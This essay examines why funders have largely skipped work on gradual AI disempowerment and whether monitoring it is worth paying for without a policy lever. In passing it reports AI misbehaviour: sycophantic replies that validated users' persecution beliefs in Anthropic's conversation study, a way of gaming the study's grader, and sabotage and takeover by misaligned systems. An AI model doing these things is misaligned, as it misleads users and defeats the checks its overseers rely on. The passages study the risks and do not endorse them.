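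Campos and Schiff describe alignment as a field without clear plans for its central technical problems or strong agreement on which problems matter most. They see this as a reason to fund radically new approaches, even though some may prove useless. Sceptics of gradual disempowerment treat the same lack of a plan as a reason not to fund work on it. Some branches of alignment research are also tiny. No more than a few dozen people have worked on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason about a world too complex for it to model.

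The lack of a known solution therefore does not explain why a problem goes unfunded. A better version of the tractability explanation is that funders may have needed a clear first step rather than a solution. Early alignment researchers turned some of their broad worries into precise problems that a mathematician or programmer could start on at once. Douglas's list offers first steps for gradual disempowerment, but many would produce historical or statistical evidence, which is harder to check than a proof or a working program. Another possible explanation is that funders thought misalignment was the greater danger and accepted worse odds of success. The history of alignment funding fits both explanations.

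### Why refusals are hard to interpret

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Coefficient Giving works on AI governance and policy, has warned outsiders against trying to infer from a refusal alone why the foundation declined a project. Writing soon after the November 2024 US elections, he said most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. He explained that the foundation declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw. Very often its staff thought a project was good but better suited to another funder, or they had other priorities that quarter.

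Muehlhauser was defending his employer, but he is right about single grants. A pattern across many applications would be more informative, though nobody outside the foundations has the figures to look for one.

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress about catastrophic risks, published the letter in which Open Philanthropy declined to fund it. The foundation praised the group's thinking on policy but doubted its political skill. It also set an "especially high bar" for lobbying organisations, because political sensitivities and less favourable tax treatment made donors' money for them scarce. Other groups were doing good work and competing for the same money. An outsider would have had little chance of guessing this combination of reasons.

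### Doubts about the risk itself

A funder might see little need for separate work on gradual disempowerment. Tom Davidson takes this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, treating gradual disempowerment as a useful way to look at misalignment and power concentration rather than as a distinct risk. A funder who agreed would support work on those two risks and record no grants for gradual disempowerment, however tractable it was.

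Two of Davidson's reasons are unrelated to remedies. He thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing might be a grave mistake. He also thinks the most distinctive version of the threat requires AI systems to stay slightly misaligned for a long time, which he doubts would happen. He expects millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment for years. Systems aligned enough to make progress would improve each new generation, while systems misaligned enough to sabotage the work would pose the danger of an ordinary AI takeover. He accepts that slight misalignment might persist, for instance if people knew how to build truthful systems but chose not to.

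Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. He said the convincing scenarios do not need misalignment if "aligned" means doing roughly what the developer wants, but agreed that they need it if the word means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The freight company's AI was aligned only in the first sense, and the depot closed. Davidson's doubt is therefore strongest for someone who expects alignment research to achieve the second, more ambitious kind of alignment.

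In a more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* alongside a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He objects that feedback in both scenarios only makes matters worse. People in them lose work and influence but barely organise against it, although new technology has repeatedly provoked resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ, rather than drift together into a permanent global loss of control. He concludes that the scenarios have limited plausibility.

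Jedlička's objection to one-way feedback is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do describe how voters and markets now correct each other, and argue that these corrections will weaken. Jedlička's examples do not refute that argument, since he admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts. His better point is that resistance may come early, while skilled workers are still hard to replace. If those workers won lasting legal protections then, losing leverage later might matter less.

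Jedlička's argument would be an odd reason to withhold money. If organised resistance can redirect AI, gradual disempowerment is less likely but also easier to influence. A study of which protests led to lasting protections would then be more valuable than if disempowerment were unstoppable. A funder who accepted his critique should therefore rate the problem as less important but more tractable. The paper appeared in August 2026, so it cannot have influenced the grants of 2024 and 2025, though some funders may already have had similar doubts.

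People can also doubt that a risk is important because they don't know what to do about it. An alignment researcher commenting on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* had many ideas for technical alignment but none for gradual disempowerment, and noticed an impulse to dismiss the concern and carry on with familiar work. This is one person's introspection, and the researcher had met similar arguments but had not read the 2025 paper. But a grantmaker with the same impulse could sincerely say that the risk seemed unimportant without realizing that this was because it seemed intractable. A survey might therefore not separate the two doubts, even if funders answered candidly.

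### Leaving it to someone else

Over a year and a half of conversations, alignment researchers gave Kulveit another reason, which was that aligned AI systems would solve the problem later, or else humanity was doomed anyway. He objects that a powerful company or government will probably own the first such systems, and that weaker AI will by then have changed what that institution wants. An AI adviser built by such an institution might not serve the people who were losing influence. Kulveit calls his account subjective and does not say how many researchers gave this reason.

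Funders can also leave a problem to one another. Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call for proposals referred applicants to the British systemic safety grants, whose first phase had already closed to applications and funded nothing on a general loss of human influence. If each funder reasonably assumes that another is better placed, the work can go unfunded even if none of them thinks the problem is hopeless or decides against funding it.

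### Too few grantmakers or too few applicants

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI staff appealed for applicants for grantmaking jobs. They expected a recruit to direct more than $30m in the first year, and said that if a post stayed empty, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. The foundation routinely hired fewer people than it planned. It had also closed a request for proposals, probably the governance call, so that staff could spend more time designing new projects and finding people to lead them.

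A shortage of staff works against small grants even when staff have no doubts about tractability. Suppose a grantmaker spends 1,500 hours a year assessing proposals and directs $30m, an average of $20,000 per hour. If the $50,000 study of Norway's oil institutions took ten hours to assess, the grantmaker would direct only $5,000 per hour, so the study would have to do four times as much good per dollar as the average grant to be worth the time.

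A part-time recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that capacity was the obstacle. He named five established organisations that he thought could each absorb another $10m, and pointed out that his own fund's temporary recruits assess such groups in a month or two. Coefficient Giving's staff answered that some organisations were deliberately seeking other donors, some were waiting in a queue, and others would not use extra money well enough. They added that creating a project takes far longer than responding to an application. The reply is reasonable, and it matters here because few established organisations working on gradual disempowerment existed to apply.

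Funders have sometimes been short of money rather than time. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder of AI safety, scores applications from −5 to +5. It used to approve those with an average score above 2.0 to 2.5, but later raised the threshold to 2.9. A fund with more money than it had time to allocate would have had little reason to do that.

A staff shortage also doesn't explain which subjects get the available hours. Coefficient Giving's staff said the projects they wanted to create included a scorecard for AI companies, better monitoring of models' reasoning, technology for verifying agreements, and more outside auditors. Verification would help with the coordination that structural risks require, but none of the four projects directly concerns people's influence over institutions. These were only a few examples out of dozens, so the omission is weak evidence of the staff's priorities.

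The other possible bottleneck is a lack of people to fund. Muehlhauser described a similar shortage in AI policy work aimed at American conservatives. Millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but after years of searching his team had found only a few opportunities that seemed good enough. A critic replied that the foundation did not know most of the people who could do the work. The same disagreement could arise over gradual disempowerment. Only seven readers sent Douglas a one-page plan, which suggests a small field, but over 300 applicants sought the British systemic grants. If a funder announces a call only to alignment researchers, historians and political scientists may never hear of it, and the funder may conclude that nobody works on the subject.

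### The outlook of a small community

According to Campos and Schiff, the people who first worried about extreme AI risk shared an unusually strong culture. It drew on transhumanism (a favourable view of a "post-human" future), online communities devoted to better reasoning, and later effective altruism. Campos and Schiff cite critics who call this culture a "near-monoculture". The group understood that AI was a problem for society as a whole but treated it mainly as a technical one. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare, by contrast, presented their causes as social problems from early on.

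This could affect which grants seem promising. Someone who regards AI risk as a technical problem will look for a computer scientist to solve it, and may not know how to judge a proposal from a sociologist. Campos and Schiff based their chapter on published literature, without interviews or an analysis of grants, and they call for research that uses those methods. Their history makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that it determined any particular decision.

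The head of the Center for AI Policy checked the backgrounds of AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, using LinkedIn profiles and official biographies. He found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation, and only a handful who had worked at mainstream charities. In an earlier count, he had found four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. He argued that such teams lean towards research and, without written scoring rules, have little to correct that bias.

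He had an interest in the result, because several of these funders had rejected his group's applications for money. He did send them a draft beforehand, and says that none of their corrections changed his main point. The census also doesn't compare what these funders supported with what differently staffed foundations chose to support. Its relevance to gradual disempowerment is doubtful, because most of the proposed work on that problem was research, and a bias towards research should have helped it get funded.

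A shared outlook may have slowed the field's growth, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because funders outside the community also seem to have largely overlooked structural risks. The Ford Foundation's $200,000 grant for AI policy was small and general. Outside reviewers helped select the British projects, which had the same gap, although the projects were chosen before the 2025 paper came out. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, belongs to the community and offered up to $4m for work on power concentration.

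### Digital minds and the largest donor

Digital minds research is the study of whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. The field is a good test of a single donor's influence, because Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore it and the donor declined.

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. Berger then named digital minds as one new area that Good Ventures did not plan to fund. Good Ventures said that rapid expansion had stretched it too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies on which its leaders felt "more bought in". It stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the affected work. It conceded that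 it was very probably giving up significant opportunities.

In the online discussion that followed, Moskovitz said he thought work on digital minds could encourage people to believe that fears about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He later took back at least part of that comment, saying that readers had misunderstood it. He also objected to the idea that he was only protecting his reputation. He said that controversial grants used up his energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than money. He hoped that other donors would fund the field, and felt fully occupied with AI safety.

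Neither Moskovitz nor Good Ventures gave low tractability as a reason. A lack of conviction could hide such a doubt, but later events suggest that something else mattered more. In May 2025 Longview, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures offered fellowships and project grants in the area, which *Digital sentience funding opportunities* describes as long overlooked. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was now willing to support it, although nobody had found a test for machine consciousness in the meantime. Longview ran a second call in the summer of 2026. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* lists more specific technical questions than the 2025 call and gives more attention to how society should respond.

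One donor's reluctance can hold back a field for a year or more, for reasons unrelated to tractability. There is no public record of Good Ventures turning down work on gradual disempowerment. But when it changed its mind in October 2025, it also became willing to consider, case by case, some recommendations in "macrostrategy", meaning research on how large-scale developments shape humanity's long-term future. That would include much of the work on gradual disempowerment, so Good Ventures had probably been closed to at least some related research until then.

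People disagree about how far one donor's preferences extend. A critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team, and Berger's figures for 2024 imply about 85%. At either level, the donor's views can discourage people from applying. An adviser to wealthy donors recalls charities asking in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea.

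Political risk influenced some of these decisions. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for certain kinds of conservative policy advocacy, and Moskovitz said he was anxious about retribution for his political work. Campos and Schiff add that close ties to AI companies may make funders reluctant to support the companies' opponents. Muehlhauser's account suggests otherwise, since his grantees regularly criticise the leading companies and propose rules that nearly all of those companies oppose. Political risk might explain why a funder would refuse to pay for a campaign to tax automated firms, but it is unlikely to explain a refusal to pay for a history of Norway's oil money.

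### The case for specialising

A donor who declines a field may be making good use of its limited attention. Its staff need to understand a field well enough to notice when a grant is going wrong, and $1m spent without that knowledge could do less good than $1m added to a programme they already know. Muehlhauser says that his team spends much of its time helping other philanthropists enter the field, and that he hopes for several funders as large as Good Ventures, each with different strengths.

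Having more funders also carries risks. The adviser who recalled those meetings would prefer two foundations the size of Coefficient Giving to one twice as big, but he concedes that new foundations would compete for the same few experienced grantmakers and might at first choose worse projects. Having more funders who can act alone also makes it more likely that one of them will be too optimistic about a harmful project and fund it. This worry is reasonable for interventions in AI policy but much weaker for basic research.

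Specialising works well when other funders can see what a specialist has left out. Berger alerted them to the gap in digital minds, although Good Ventures' announcement did not list the areas it was leaving. Foundations do not usually announce the fields they never entered. Muehlhauser has said that his team is unsure whether loss of control or concentration of power is the greater worry, and therefore puts most of its money into training people and producing basic knowledge. That policy allows for research on gradual disempowerment, but another funder could not tell from it whether anyone planned to fund such research.

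### What the evidence can separate

Funders have backed work on both alignment and digital minds, so they do not avoid every problem without a known solution. Political exposure is also unlikely to explain the shortage of research grants, and one donor's reluctance can affect funding even without doubts about tractability. The evidence cannot show whether funders think gradual disempowerment is unimportant or think nobody has a good first step. Either belief could lead them to refuse funding, and the second can cause the first. Staff shortages, a lack of applicants and a narrow network are equally hard to tell apart, because each can result in no recorded grants.

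A funder could learn more by reserving $5m for structural AI risks for two years, hiring one grantmaker to work only on them, and advertising well beyond the AI safety community. If good proposals arrived and the money was spent, the main obstacle would have been a shortage of staff or a narrow network. If few proposals arrived, the field would need training and recruitment before larger grants. If many arrived but the grantmaker rejected most of them, the written reasons would be the first direct evidence of whether tractability was the problem.

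## Whether monitoring is worth funding without a policy lever

A funder who reserved $5m to find out why structural work goes unfunded would know what to do with each likely answer. Proposals to monitor gradual disempowerment itself are harder to defend because they lack a policy lever, which is an action that an identified body could take in response to a finding. Researchers could, for example, count how many decisions companies and ministries leave to AI each year, but nobody has agreed what to do if the number rises.

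### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision with a piece of information rather than without it:

Value of information = expected result of the best choice made with the information − expected result of the best choice made without it

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with it rather than without it. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Schlaifer measured this gain in money in 1959, and Howard later used the highest price a decision-maker should pay for the information. If the decision-maker would make the same choice whatever the data showed, the gain is zero. Stanford's teaching slide *Value-of-Information* says that information has no value "if you will not change your decision". This is the standard objection to monitoring without a policy lever. The value also has an upper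 limit, because no source can be worth more than perfect information, which removes all uncertainty, as *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, explains.

Coefficient Giving included a mild version of the objection in its AI governance call. It suggested asking whether any of the most plausible results of a research project would have "concrete implications for strategy or policy". It called this a useful test but did not require projects to pass it. The call also listed an AI incident database and tools for monitoring AI capabilities among the projects it might support.

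The word "strategy" makes the test much easier to pass. A survey of how often officials overrule AI advice might have no implications for any law now under discussion, but it could change which project a foundation funds next.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a country is drifting towards a serious loss of human influence, which would cost it 100 units. A reform would cost 30 units and prevent the loss. Without any data, the government should not act, because it would be spending 30 to avoid an expected loss of 20.

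With perfect data, the government would know whether the drift was real. If it was, the government would spend 30 to avoid losing 100, a gain of 70. If it was not, the government would do nothing, as it would without the data. Perfect data are therefore worth 0.2 × 70 = 14 units.

In practice, an indicator is sometimes wrong. Suppose it raises an alarm in 70% of cases where the drift is real and in 10% of cases where it is not, and the government carries out the reform after every alarm.

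| Situation | Probability | Loss without monitoring | Loss with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real drift, alarm | 14% | 100 | 30 |
| Real drift, no alarm | 6% | 100 | 100 |
| No drift, false alarm | 8% | 0 | 30 |
| No drift, no alarm | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss | | 20 | 12.6 |

The indicator is worth 20 − 12.6 = 7.4 units. Perfect data would be worth 6.6 units more, because missed cases reduce the indicator's value by 4.2 units and needless reforms reduce it by 2.4.

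If monitoring costs 2 units, it is worth funding only when the chance that someone can carry out the reform exceeds 2 ÷ 7.4, or about 27%.

The power to impose the reform is also worthless without the data. Suppose a campaign persuaded parliament to give ministers that power, but nobody monitored anything. Ministers would still be right not to use the power, since 30 is more than 20. The textbook ArtInt uses the term "value of control" for how much it is worth to be able to set a variable instead of leaving it to chance. In this example, control and information are each worth nothing alone, but together they are worth 7.4 units before the cost of obtaining them. A foundation that assessed the monitoring proposal and the campaign separately could correctly reject each one and so miss a good pair of grants.

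The indicator's value also depends on what the decision-maker already believes. A minister who thinks there is only a 2% chance of serious drift would not act even after an alarm, which would raise that estimate to only about 13%, still too low to justify the reform. A minister who puts the chance at 60% would carry out the reform even without an alarm. With these error rates, the indicator can change a minister's decision only if their starting estimate is between about 6% and 56%. Convinced advocates may therefore get less from monitoring than undecided people.

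### The chance that someone can act

The chance that matters is the chance that someone would carry out such a reform after monitoring had raised an alarm. The chance today is probably well below 27%, but data can help create a policy lever by giving a campaign its evidence or a minister a reason to spend money. If the chance is 10% without monitoring and 30% after an alarm, the indicator is worth 0.3 × 7.4 = 2.2 units, slightly more than it costs. Using the 10% figure would give 0.74 units and wrongly suggest that the indicator isn't worth funding.

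This argument is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants a grant for data can assert that the data will create the political will to use them. The value of monitoring also depends on which alarms people can act on. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the means of correcting their institutions as the drift proceeds, so people may be least able to act when an alarm is true. Suppose someone could act after half of the false alarms but only 15% of the true ones. The monitoring would then be worth only 0.27 units, even though the average chance of action across all alarms, about 28%, looks just high enough. The value is low because the country carries out too many unnecessary reforms and too few necessary ones.

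A funder should therefore ask who could act if the drift were real. An independent court or an opposition party might be better placed to act than a ministry that already depends on AI advice.

### Reasons to start early

Some data are lost if nobody saves them. *Who's in Charge*, a study led by Mrinank Sharma of the AI company Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in one week of December 2025. The aim was to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Checking whether such conversations were becoming more common required older data, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time.

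For the trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. The researchers could not say why. Vulnerable users might have become more likely to leave ratings, or users might have become more willing to disclose personal problems. A random sample of ordinary conversations from 2024 would have removed at least the doubt about who leaves ratings, but more funding can't produce one now because the original conversations are gone.

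The argument from lost baselines is weaker for measures that can be reconstructed later. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track labour's share of national income and the complexity of legislation, among other things. A researcher in 2035 could reconstruct both, because economists already have more than a century of figures for labour's share in the United States, which has stayed near 60%, and parliaments keep their old statutes. Records such as those of civil servants overruling AI systems deserve money first, because if a department does not make them at the time, there may be nothing to reconstruct.

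Saving data can also be much cheaper than analysing them. Suppose that in the invented example, storing the raw records costs 0.5 units now and turning them into an indicator costs another 1.5, which the funder pays only if a lever appears. The programme is then worth funding if the chance of a lever exceeds about 8.5%, instead of 27%. But archived records do not persuade anyone, so this approach gives up most of the hope that data will help create the lever.

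Another reason to start monitoring early is that published figures can attract researchers to a problem and give voters something to demand action on. Advocates can point to the long records of atmospheric carbon dioxide and ozone. But such figures do not always lead to action, and they may be reassuring. If a survey found that officials overruled AI advice as often in 2030 as in 2026, fewer people would want to work on the problem. A funder who wanted to know the truth should still regard the survey as a success, even though the result would disappoint campaigners.

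The reason that depends least on politics is that funders can act on the results themselves, without any government action. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, ran a tournament in which people forecast AI progress and the risk of human extinction. The forecasts implied that AI models would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, and that those scores did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the institute's chief executive reports being told that these results helped prompt Coefficient Giving's request for proposals on better benchmarks.

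Something similar could happen with structural risks. If a survey showed that tax officials almost never overruled AI advice while judges often did, a foundation would have a good idea where to send its next $1m. But redirecting $1m is worth far less than a national reform. If better grantmaking is the only plausible use for the data, the budget for collecting them should be small.

### Late alarms, gamed indicators and lost effort

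Alarms may come too late. By the time a survey shows that boards no longer dare to disagree with their AI systems, the companies may have lost the staff who knew how to operate without those systems. Suppose the reform still costs 30 units but now prevents only half of the loss. A true alarm then gains 20 units instead of 70, and the indicator's value falls from 7.4 units to 0.4. With alarms this late, the programme would not be worth funding even if someone could certainly act on them.

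Shortening the delay between an alarm and a response is a better answer than starting to monitor earlier, which helps only if the early readings contain a signal. Coefficient Giving's governance call invited work on "if-then commitments", in which an AI company agrees in advance what it will do if its models reach a certain level of ability. A civil service could make a similar promise, for instance to bring back a second human reviewer if officials accepted more than 95% of an AI system's recommendations. The 95% threshold would be arbitrary, but officials could agree on it while they still had the staff to provide the reviews.

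People may also game an indicator once something depends on it. *Who's in Charge* used an AI grader to judge whether an assistant's reply disempowered the user. The grader sometimes reached different verdicts on identical advice because one version included a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who trained a model to satisfy this grader could improve its score by adding the phrase to every reply. Similarly, a board that had to show human oversight could do so by overruling its AI system on ten trivial matters a year.

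If gaming reduced the share of real cases that the indicator caught from 70% to 30%, its value would fall to 1.8 units, less than the cost. Funders can defend against gaming by using several measures, changing them from time to time and auditing a sample of decisions in depth. The lack of a policy lever also helps, because companies have much less reason to distort a figure when no rule or penalty depends on it. Figures collected before a policy exists may therefore be the least distorted that anyone ever gets.

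Another objection is that measurement can replace action. A minister under pressure can commission a study, and a foundation can fund a dashboard because it is less controversial than a campaign. Measurement also risks self-deception. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argues that forecasting is fun, resembles a game and gives people an illusion of improving the world's knowledge.

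Monitoring may delay action if officials treat the data as a reason to wait for more data. The textbook result that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the decision-maker then makes the best choice. A grant can reduce the danger by setting a date on which somebody has to decide, whether or not the results are clear. The objection is also weaker for gradual disempowerment than for most problems, since there is no plan that would go unfunded while researchers collect data.

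Monitoring takes money and staff time away from other work, and this objection has no general answer. Coefficient Giving is short of staff, so the hours a grantmaker spends on a monitoring grant matter as well as the money. If the resources behind the 2 units in the example could have done 3 units of good elsewhere, the chance of a lever would have to exceed 41% instead of 27%. Renewing a grant to an organisation that the staff already know usually takes fewer hours than funding a new monitoring body, which gives established data organisations an advantage unrelated to what they measure.

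### Which decisions the proposed metrics could change

Kulveit and colleagues list measurement first among four kinds of response to gradual disempowerment. They want metrics for the economy, culture and politics, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. They also want early warnings of feedback between the three, for example when AI-heavy companies turn profits into political influence.

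Kulveit and colleagues list possible remedies separately from the metrics and do not say which reading of which metric should trigger which remedy. If the fraction of corporate decisions made mainly by AI reached 40%, a legislature could not tell from this alone whether to act, because they leave open where the critical thresholds lie and how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. They also expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, so a successful reform might only delay the loss, in which case the 70-unit gain in the example would be too high.

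The proposed metrics therefore do badly on Coefficient Giving's test as a guide to legislation, but better as a guide to research strategy. The least certain part of the theory is whether institutions weaken together, and data on several institutions at once would provide direct evidence about this. If companies delegated far more to AI while courts and elections continued to restrain them, a funder would have reason to move money to other risks. If courts and elections weakened as delegation grew, the case for larger grants would be stronger, though other causes, such as a recession, could produce the same pattern. In the near term, the metrics are most likely to change how seriously funders take the theory.

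### The Epoch AI renewal

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, collects data on the computing power, cost and abilities of AI systems. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68m for Epoch over three years, more than double what the foundation had provided in the previous four. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a general grant of $22.7m in October 2026, which is one-third of the $68m. Epoch spent $5m in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects Epoch to roughly triple its capacity, with more data and benchmarks and new programmes on the economics of AI.

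Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies. According to a supporter's assessment on Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, Epoch's main purpose is to help important decision-makers in government, business and AI safety be well informed. On a strict reading, this is monitoring without a policy lever, and a large funder has paid for it generously.

Some of its users can point to decisions, however. In Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser says that Coefficient Giving's grant strategy depends heavily on how soon very powerful AI will arrive, and that the funder often takes the numbers for its estimates from Epoch's reports. Google DeepMind uses a method it developed with Epoch to understand the abilities of its unreleased models. A think tank used Epoch's database in a report on Germany's computing capacity, and the report informed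 conversations with senior policymakers there. Epoch chose to publish these testimonials, and only those from Coefficient Giving and Google DeepMind come from organizations that make the decisions in question.

The grantmaking use alone could justify the price. If Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion a year to AI safety for three years, Epoch's data would repay $68m by making those grants a little over 2% more effective. It is hard to establish whether the data achieve that, and Muehlhauser has a stake in the answer because he was one of the two grantmakers who recommended the renewal.

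Data on computing power can also inform rules that already exist or that legislators are drafting. Epoch gives the example of a regulation that applies to AI developers above a certain threshold of computing power. Epoch could estimate how many developers the rule would cover and point out that the threshold must rise if the government wants to keep that number small. No comparable rule exists for human influence. For example, no law applies to companies whose boards have stopped disagreeing with their AI systems, so regulators would have no threshold to adjust if they learned how many such companies there were.

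Epoch has begun to collect data somewhat closer to structural drift. In January 2026 it was seeking funding for a three-month study of how AI was spreading through different places and uses. By November, Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* included polling on how Americans use AI at home and at work and how they feel about it, and an estimate that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge the use of language models. But adoption is only loosely related to a loss of influence. A biologist who uses a language model to tidy up her English has lost nothing important. The freight company's directors would have truthfully told a pollster that they used AI and were satisfied with it. A poll would come closer to measuring loss of influence if it asked people whether they could refuse the AI's advice and what they would lose by refusing.

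The renewal suggests that Coefficient Giving does not require every monitoring grant to be tied to a law. It provides no evidence that the foundation would fund measures of human influence, which have fewer users and for which there is less agreement on what to count.

### The end of the Forecasting Fund

In February 2026, several months before it announced the Epoch renewal, Coefficient Giving said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. The fund had paid for prediction platforms, tournaments and research on methods. At the time, it was partway through assessing proposals for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. It had planned to award $8m to $10m for these tools, but told applicants to expect fewer grants than it had announced. According to Coefficient Giving, the fund has been inactive since 30 March, but other programmes, including the one on AI, still make important forecasting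 grants.

In its call for proposals for the cancelled fund, Coefficient Giving set a demanding standard by asking for "action-guiding" forecasts. It explained that a candidate's chance of winning an election might rise from 45% to 60% without giving most people a reason to act differently. It preferred conditional forecasts, such as the level of emissions to expect if a government introduced a particular carbon tax. The same distinction applies to gradual disempowerment. A forecast that AI will make half of all corporate decisions by 2032 is interesting, but a forecast of how far an oversight law would reduce that share could help legislators decide whether to pass it.

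A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100m on forecasting, and found no case in which forecasting had demonstrably improved decisions about an important outcome. The critic compared this with campaigns for caged hens, whose results anyone can count, and argued that hits-based giving requires funders to stop when the successes do not come.

In reply, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive said that forecasts had influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised American national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. A commenter doubted that influencing the companies' policies was an achievement, because the policies were not very good. The chief executive had an obvious interest in the argument, but admitted that the field's impact had been "far from the dream" and that experts and skilled forecasters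 had often underestimated AI progress. The call for better benchmarks is still the clearest public example of a decision that forecasts affected, though they were only part of the reason for it.

Coefficient Giving did not explain the closure in either of its notices. It may have agreed with critics that general work on forecasting was not changing enough decisions. Moving the remaining grants into other programmes is consistent with this, since forecasting work on AI now competes for funding with other ways of making AI safer. But if the foundation was short of staff, it could also have closed a small programme to free its grantmakers. In either case, the closure is a warning to anyone who proposes a general observatory of human influence. Forecasting had enthusiastic supporters, a respectable scientific basis and ample funding, but after years of work its defenders still had trouble naming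 the decisions it had improved.

### A lever inside the company

The study of Claude conversations found that severe problems were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In a typical case, the assistant agreed with a user who believed that relatives or government agents were persecuting them. The rate of moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion ranged from about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle to under 1% in those about software. The researchers warn that their classifiers make mistakes and that the figures are imprecise.

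Several results bear on how Anthropic trains its models. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average. The exceptions were conversations that showed signs of actual harm to users' moral judgements or actions, where users often expressed regret. Developers commonly train assistants with a preference model, which predicts the replies people will like best. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that take over a user's judgement. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering replies.

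Here Anthropic could act without any new law by building preference models that reward replies for supporting the user's own judgement, as the researchers recommend. It could also keep a random sample of conversations each year, with suitable privacy protection, so that the next study of trends would not depend on ratings. The people who collected the data worked for or with Anthropic, so their findings can lead to decisions more quickly. It also means that outsiders have to rely on the company to continue the measurements when the results are embarrassing.

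However, the study measures whether a conversation misleads a person or leads them to act against their values, which is different from gradual disempowerment. The researchers note that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could happen with or without either effect. The freight company's directors understood their situation and knew what they valued. If they had discussed the depot with an assistant that respected their judgement in every reply, the study's classifiers would have flagged nothing.

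Competition could weaken Anthropic's lever too. If users prefer an assistant that confirms their suspicions and writes their messages for them, a company that trains its model to leave decisions to users may lose customers to one that does not. An experiment that offered users both kinds of assistant for several months could show how many customers the company would lose.

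## Past monitoring programmes that began before a policy existed

Advocates of early monitoring usually cite two environmental records. British scientists began measuring ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica in 1957, and the chemist Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano, in 1958. Neither project started as a guide to policy, and funders came close to ending both. The ozone record led to the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The carbon dioxide record had been running for 34 years when governments signed the first climate treaty.

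### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

Keeling described his funding troubles in a memoir, "Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth". Spencer Weart's *Money for Keeling* (2024), a history written for the American Institute of Physics, draws on the memoir, Keeling's files and an interview with him.

Before Keeling, Scandinavian institutions had set up 15 stations in the mid-1950s to measure carbon dioxide, but the readings changed whenever the wind brought air from a forest or a factory. One expert thought it "almost hopeless" to get a reliable figure that way. Keeling, then at the California Institute of Technology, used more precise methods in remote places and kept getting the same number. Some of his early funding came from a foundation that car and oil companies had created to study smog, and some from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which was interested in isotopes.

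The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme in 1957 and 1958, then paid for Keeling's instruments. By November 1958 that money was running out. Hans Suess, a senior colleague, gave up about $10,000 meant for his own carbon-14 research so Keeling could continue. Agencies at the time let scientists move money around in a way few would allow now.

Two years of data were enough to show that carbon dioxide was rising, and Keeling published the result in 1960, but Congress soon cut the science budget. The US Weather Bureau stopped funding research that had no direct use in forecasting, and the staff at Mauna Loa heard that their observatory would probably close. The carbon dioxide programme needed about $100,000 a year. In spring 1964 the instrument broke down, leaving a gap in the record, and Keeling used the failure to argue for a full-time technician. In 1965 a White House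 advisory panel endorsed monitoring "for at least the next several decades", but the endorsement secured only minimal funding for the next few years.

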